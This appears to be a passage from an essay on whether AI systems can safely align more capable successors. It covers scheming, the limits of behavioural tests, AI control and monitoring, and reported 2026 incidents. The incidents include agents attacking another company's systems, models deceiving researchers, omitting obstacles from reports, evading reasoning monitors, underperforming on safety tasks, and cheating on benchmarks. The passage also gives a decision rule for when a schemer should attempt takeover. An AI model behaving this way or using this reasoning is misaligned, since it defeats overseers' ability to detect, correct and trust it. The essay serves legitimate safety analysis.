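Scheming makes this worse, because a scheming A[1] tries to do just what a trustworthy agent would do until it gets the job of building A[2].

Suppose overseers think there is a 20% chance that an agent is scheming. A trustworthy agent always passes their tests, and a schemer passes each test with probability q. After n passes, the chance that the agent is scheming is

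0.2qⁿ/(0.2qⁿ + 0.8).

If a schemer gives itself away in one test out of 20, then q = 0.95, and 100 passes reduce the chance that the AI is a schemer from 20% to about 0.15%. If it gives itself away in one test out of 10,000, 100 passes reduce that chance only to 19.8%. Passing tests is therefore strong evidence against clumsy scheming but almost no evidence against careful scheming, however many steps of the chain the tests cover.

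Not every schemer would wait, though. Suppose an agent cares only about taking over, and developers will remove its aims if it tries and fails. It could try now, with a chance p of success, or wait until its chance is P. But developers may retrain or replace it first, so there is only a probability s that something with its aims will still exist by then. It should try now if

p > sP.

With P = 95% and s = 90%, it waits until its chance of success is about 86%. With s = 20%, it tries as soon as that chance is above 19%, and its first attempts will probably fail where people can see them. Companies replace their models every few months, which lowers s. But if a model's aims pass to its successors, as a fondness for owls did in the experiments on subliminal learning, s goes up again.

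### Whether smaller failures would come first

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects plenty of warning. In the discussion of *A non review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, he says the story of Bob leaves out many generations of Bobs, each with more responsibility than the last. Bob would start as an intern, later manage other Bobs, and perhaps become the real mayor of a town. To surprise everyone at the end, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak thinks misaligned models are much more likely to cause a series of increasingly large failures.

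The number of copies supports Barak's view that people would have more than one chance to respond. If 10,000 copies of a model each had a 0.1% chance of misjudging the situation and acting too early, people would see about ten attempts. Barak doesn't claim that people would respond well. They might explain the failed attempts away, but then they would have missed many chances.

Yudkowsky replied that moving continuously from one period to the other doesn't remove the need to generalise between them. Another participant imagined an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try once the estimate reaches 23%. It behaves well for 22 days. A careful company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If the attempt fails, the company has something to study. But the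 company didn't know the threshold beforehand, and it still has to ensure that the next AI won't try even above 23%.

Greenblatt thinks that people can probably study schemers in advance, but that this could easily go badly. Suppose schemers cooperate, can hide reliably above some capability level X, and can take over only above a much higher level Y. People can then study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. Just below X, many schemers would already escape notice. If a treatment seemed to stop the scheming, people couldn't tell whether it had worked or had only taught the models to hide slightly better. In terms of the inequality above, cooperation makes s close to 1, because a schemer doesn't mind if a later model takes over instead.

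One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming expects visible misbehaviour to fall toward zero as models get better at recognising tests and developers train against whatever they observe. This would look like progress even if the models had not become more trustworthy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, agrees with Barak that AI progress will be fairly continuous, but thinks it will be too fast for people to catch and learn from several failed takeovers before one succeeds.

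Later events partly support Barak. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the attack showed that OpenAI shouldn't rely only on sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), and that it now monitors its frontier models in most settings. So a serious failure did come well before a catastrophe, and OpenAI changed its methods in response. But people can't tell from an attack they noticed whether other agents are waiting to act.

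### Clymer's reply

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Clymer accepts part of the before-and-after argument. He agrees that nobody can predict what an AI will do in an environment vastly different from its training environment, but he thinks people can avoid putting an AI in one. In his view, they only need an agent they can trust with research tasks of about a year, because each later generation has to align only a slightly stronger successor.

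He was asked, in effect, how people could oversee research they can't evaluate. He responded with a question about superintelligences that build Dyson spheres, vast structures that collect a star's energy. People wouldn't oversee that work. A slightly weaker superintelligence would, and a still weaker one would have overseen that overseer. He argues that this doesn't merely hide one huge distribution shift inside many small ones, because stronger agents produce work that is harder to check but can also put more work into checking.

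Suppose power rises from 1 to 1,024 in ten doublings, and an agent can overpower everyone else once it reaches 300. The step from 256 to 512 crosses that threshold, and nobody has ever observed an agent above it. If each step raised power by 1%, the chain would need about 700 steps, but one of them would still cross the threshold. Smaller steps are valuable because they make each successor easier to understand, but they don't help with a change in behaviour that depends on whether the agent can overpower everyone else.

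Clymer's best answer is that the overseers at this step would be almost as capable as the agent they were checking. They could look for thoughts such as "I will do these tasks safely and defect later", and would be much better at this than people. But they have never held power that couldn't be taken back either, so the answer works only if they are trustworthy for reasons that don't depend on their weakness. Clymer accepts this. In his scheme, a three-month researcher can control a six-month one while it does short tasks, but has to trust it to build the twelve-month one. He therefore thinks people's main job is to make sure the early agents aren't scheming.

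A critic then asked what people should do when they find a scheming thought, since training against it may only teach the model to hide it. Clymer suggested training against one detection tool and using a different one to check whether the scheming was gone. The critic replied that people mostly wouldn't know whether they had made progress or lost their ability to detect scheming, and called this the central difficulty of alignment. Clymer agreed that the work would need a lot of paranoia. Someone else suggested that when scheming is found, people should stop ordinary training, quarantine the model, and have earlier models study how it works. This is safer, but it delays the next step until somebody understands the fault.

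Other critics doubt that alignment scales as easily as the chain requires. If alignment has a simple core, a modest agent might preserve it at every level. But many people who favour gradual methods expect to remove bad behaviour one case at a time, and each level may bring new cases that the old ones don't prepare anyone for. For example, an overseer that can detect when a model doesn't know the answer will be better at preventing invented facts, but hardly better at preventing flattery. An overseer that has learned to stop chatbots from offending people might next have to check whether an AI's drug designs are safe. One critic pointed out that fixing security holes hasn't rid software of them, because engineers keep adding features.

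Clymer thinks these arguments are too messy to justify confidence in either direction. He sees no reason why a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher, working together, would suddenly want to take over. In his experience, models that rarely scheme tend to report one another, so they can monitor each other fairly well. Such monitoring would help against occasional bad behaviour, but much less against the cooperating schemers in Greenblatt's example.

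Clymer expects developers to train agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then on some harder ones. Yudkowsky asked how this could produce good judgement about alignment if people can't tell good arguments from bad. For example, if a foundation's judges always give the prize to the most reassuring essay about AI risk, an AI that learns from their decisions will learn to reassure. Clymer would instead look at how an agent changes its mind when it sees new evidence. If it does so as reasonably as the most reasonable people, and it isn't scheming, he expects its conclusions after long research to be about as good as theirs.

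### Which research people can check

Carlsmith has examined in more detail how people could check AI systems that do alignment research. He focuses on an AI that safely matches the best human researchers. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this more modest system, and he thinks they might be able to build it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence.

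Some alignment research tries to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Much of the rest is like ordinary science, in which researchers interpret experiments and test their interpretations with new ones. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking this work, because people have a good record of judging research in physics and biology. He worries more about research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing, such as an account of how AI might cause a disaster or an overall plan for preventing one. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong in this group because experiments could test it.

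He would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for judging everything else. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI at level 1 and test it at level 2 to get some idea of how it will do at level 3. Carlsmith says this doesn't work on a schemer. A reader pointed out that it could also fail without scheming. An AI that has learned to write what looks good to people may do as well at levels 1 and 2 as one that has learned to be right.

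Another reader raised a problem with omissions. People can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing a specific key idea, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that this problem would also hold back the automation of other sciences, so companies would have a strong incentive to solve it. That is reasonable for research skill, but the omission that matters most for the chain is an undiscovered reason not to trust the successor.

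The handover also moves the AI from situations where bad behaviour does little harm to ones where it would be catastrophic. Carlsmith proposes getting good behaviour in the safe situations, making sure the AI isn't faking it, and then studying how well the good behaviour carries over to the dangerous ones. He describes this as a way of breaking the problem into parts, not as a solution.

Commerce doesn't provide much practice at giving an agent power that can't be taken back. One reader imagined giving an AI $100,000 and promising it a reward if it turned the money into $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before paying, to see whether any fraud came to light. This could work very well for making money, because the owner can refuse to pay. It wouldn't prevent a takeover, because an AI that had taken over could simply take the reward. Another reader concluded that capabilities research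 may be easier to automate than alignment research, because people can recover from almost any failure in capabilities research and try again.

One critic thinks nobody needs such detailed objections to reject the plan. In the critic's view, a company that says slightly superhuman AI will align superintelligent AI is admitting that it can't solve the problem itself, and is proposing to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with an untried method when failure would be catastrophic. The critic compares this to planning a Moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking, and calling the switch from maple rockets to oak ones good progress. Companies could reply that a more reckless competitor would otherwise build superintelligence first. The critic thinks they should then say openly that their plan is frighteningly risky and support a worldwide halt. This is a good argument against being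 confident in the plan, but it doesn't identify a step that fails, so it provides no way to estimate how likely failure is.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI systems that already do some alignment research. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to reduce one fault at a time in small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters). The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), power seeking and concealing uncertainty.

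Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. If a monitor approved the code, the copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the copies never saw. The copies could read one another's results, and they continued for up to 48 hours.

If a model scored b before training and t afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closed

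(t − b)/(1 − b)

of the gap. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of it. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that does well on two of them and achieves nothing on the third gets zero. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the peculiarities of one benchmark.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on benchmarks that the copies had not known about, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all of the longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the fault. But scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions, but their tests could miss a drop of about 11 points.

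Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults, and the AI systems overtook the humans after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the AI systems' results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the AI score is the best of about 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that AI systems can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 that the researchers were paid.

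A monitor and a second review identified cheating in 39 of the copies' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, a copy retrained the same model to get a higher score by chance. In others, copies imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that the copies weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

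In another experiment, which resembles a real link in the chain, Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Sonnet could only write training data, not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, roughly 2,400 examples, raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scores 72%.

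This is good evidence for premise 3 when somebody has already described the fault and can measure it. An AI made most of the necessary improvements to a stronger model with very little data. It is much weaker evidence for premise 6, because people chose the ten faults and how to measure them, and neither model had a realistic chance to seize power. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can improve a score for a fault that nobody has discovered, and that a fault too minor to notice in one model could become dangerous in its successor.

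They also expect alignment work to slow down when faults appear only after days of independent work. If each of 150 attempts took three days to assess, five copies running in parallel would need three months instead of two days.

### How large the steps are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the best model's score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points every three months. The overseer in the experiment, Sonnet 5, scores 156, and the successor, Opus 4.8, scores 158. At this rate, the successor was about seven weeks ahead, which fits Clymer's picture of small, regular steps.

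Particular skills can change much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% the same day when run with different software, which included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory.

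An overseer that is only a few points behind its successor on the index could therefore lack a skill that the successor has. This is harmless if the skill is solving puzzles, but not if the skill is deceiving overseers. The two scores for Astra also mean that overseers need to test a successor with the tools it will have when they put it to work. Otherwise the agent they approve may be much less capable than the one they use.

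The steps may also get larger. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for the ability to speed up AI development.

### A release that failed its check

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but that in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and acted outside its assigned tasks (summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

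The overseers found the problem and stopped, although stopping was expensive, which is what a chain needs when a successor is bad. But the test could only catch a model that misbehaved during the test. Suppose that out of 100 possible successors, 60 are trustworthy, 30 misbehave in tests, and 10 behave well until they have more power. Testing removes the 30, so the chance of getting a bad successor falls from 40% to 14%. That is a large improvement, but the test can't detect any of the bad successors that remain.

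OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the OpenAI system card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra does worse on tasks presented as safety research than on matching tasks presented as capabilities research, for reasons that remain unclear.

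OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use, and another before public release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and gives its frontier models no live internet access. As a model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This order is sensible, but it means much of the evidence about a model's alignment comes from when the model could do the least.

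OpenAI can still withdraw the model at each of these stages, but it could not do so after a handover. An AI might meet Greenblatt's conditions, showing no sign of scheming and behaving well on the hardest open-ended tasks, but it would have done so while people could still switch it off.
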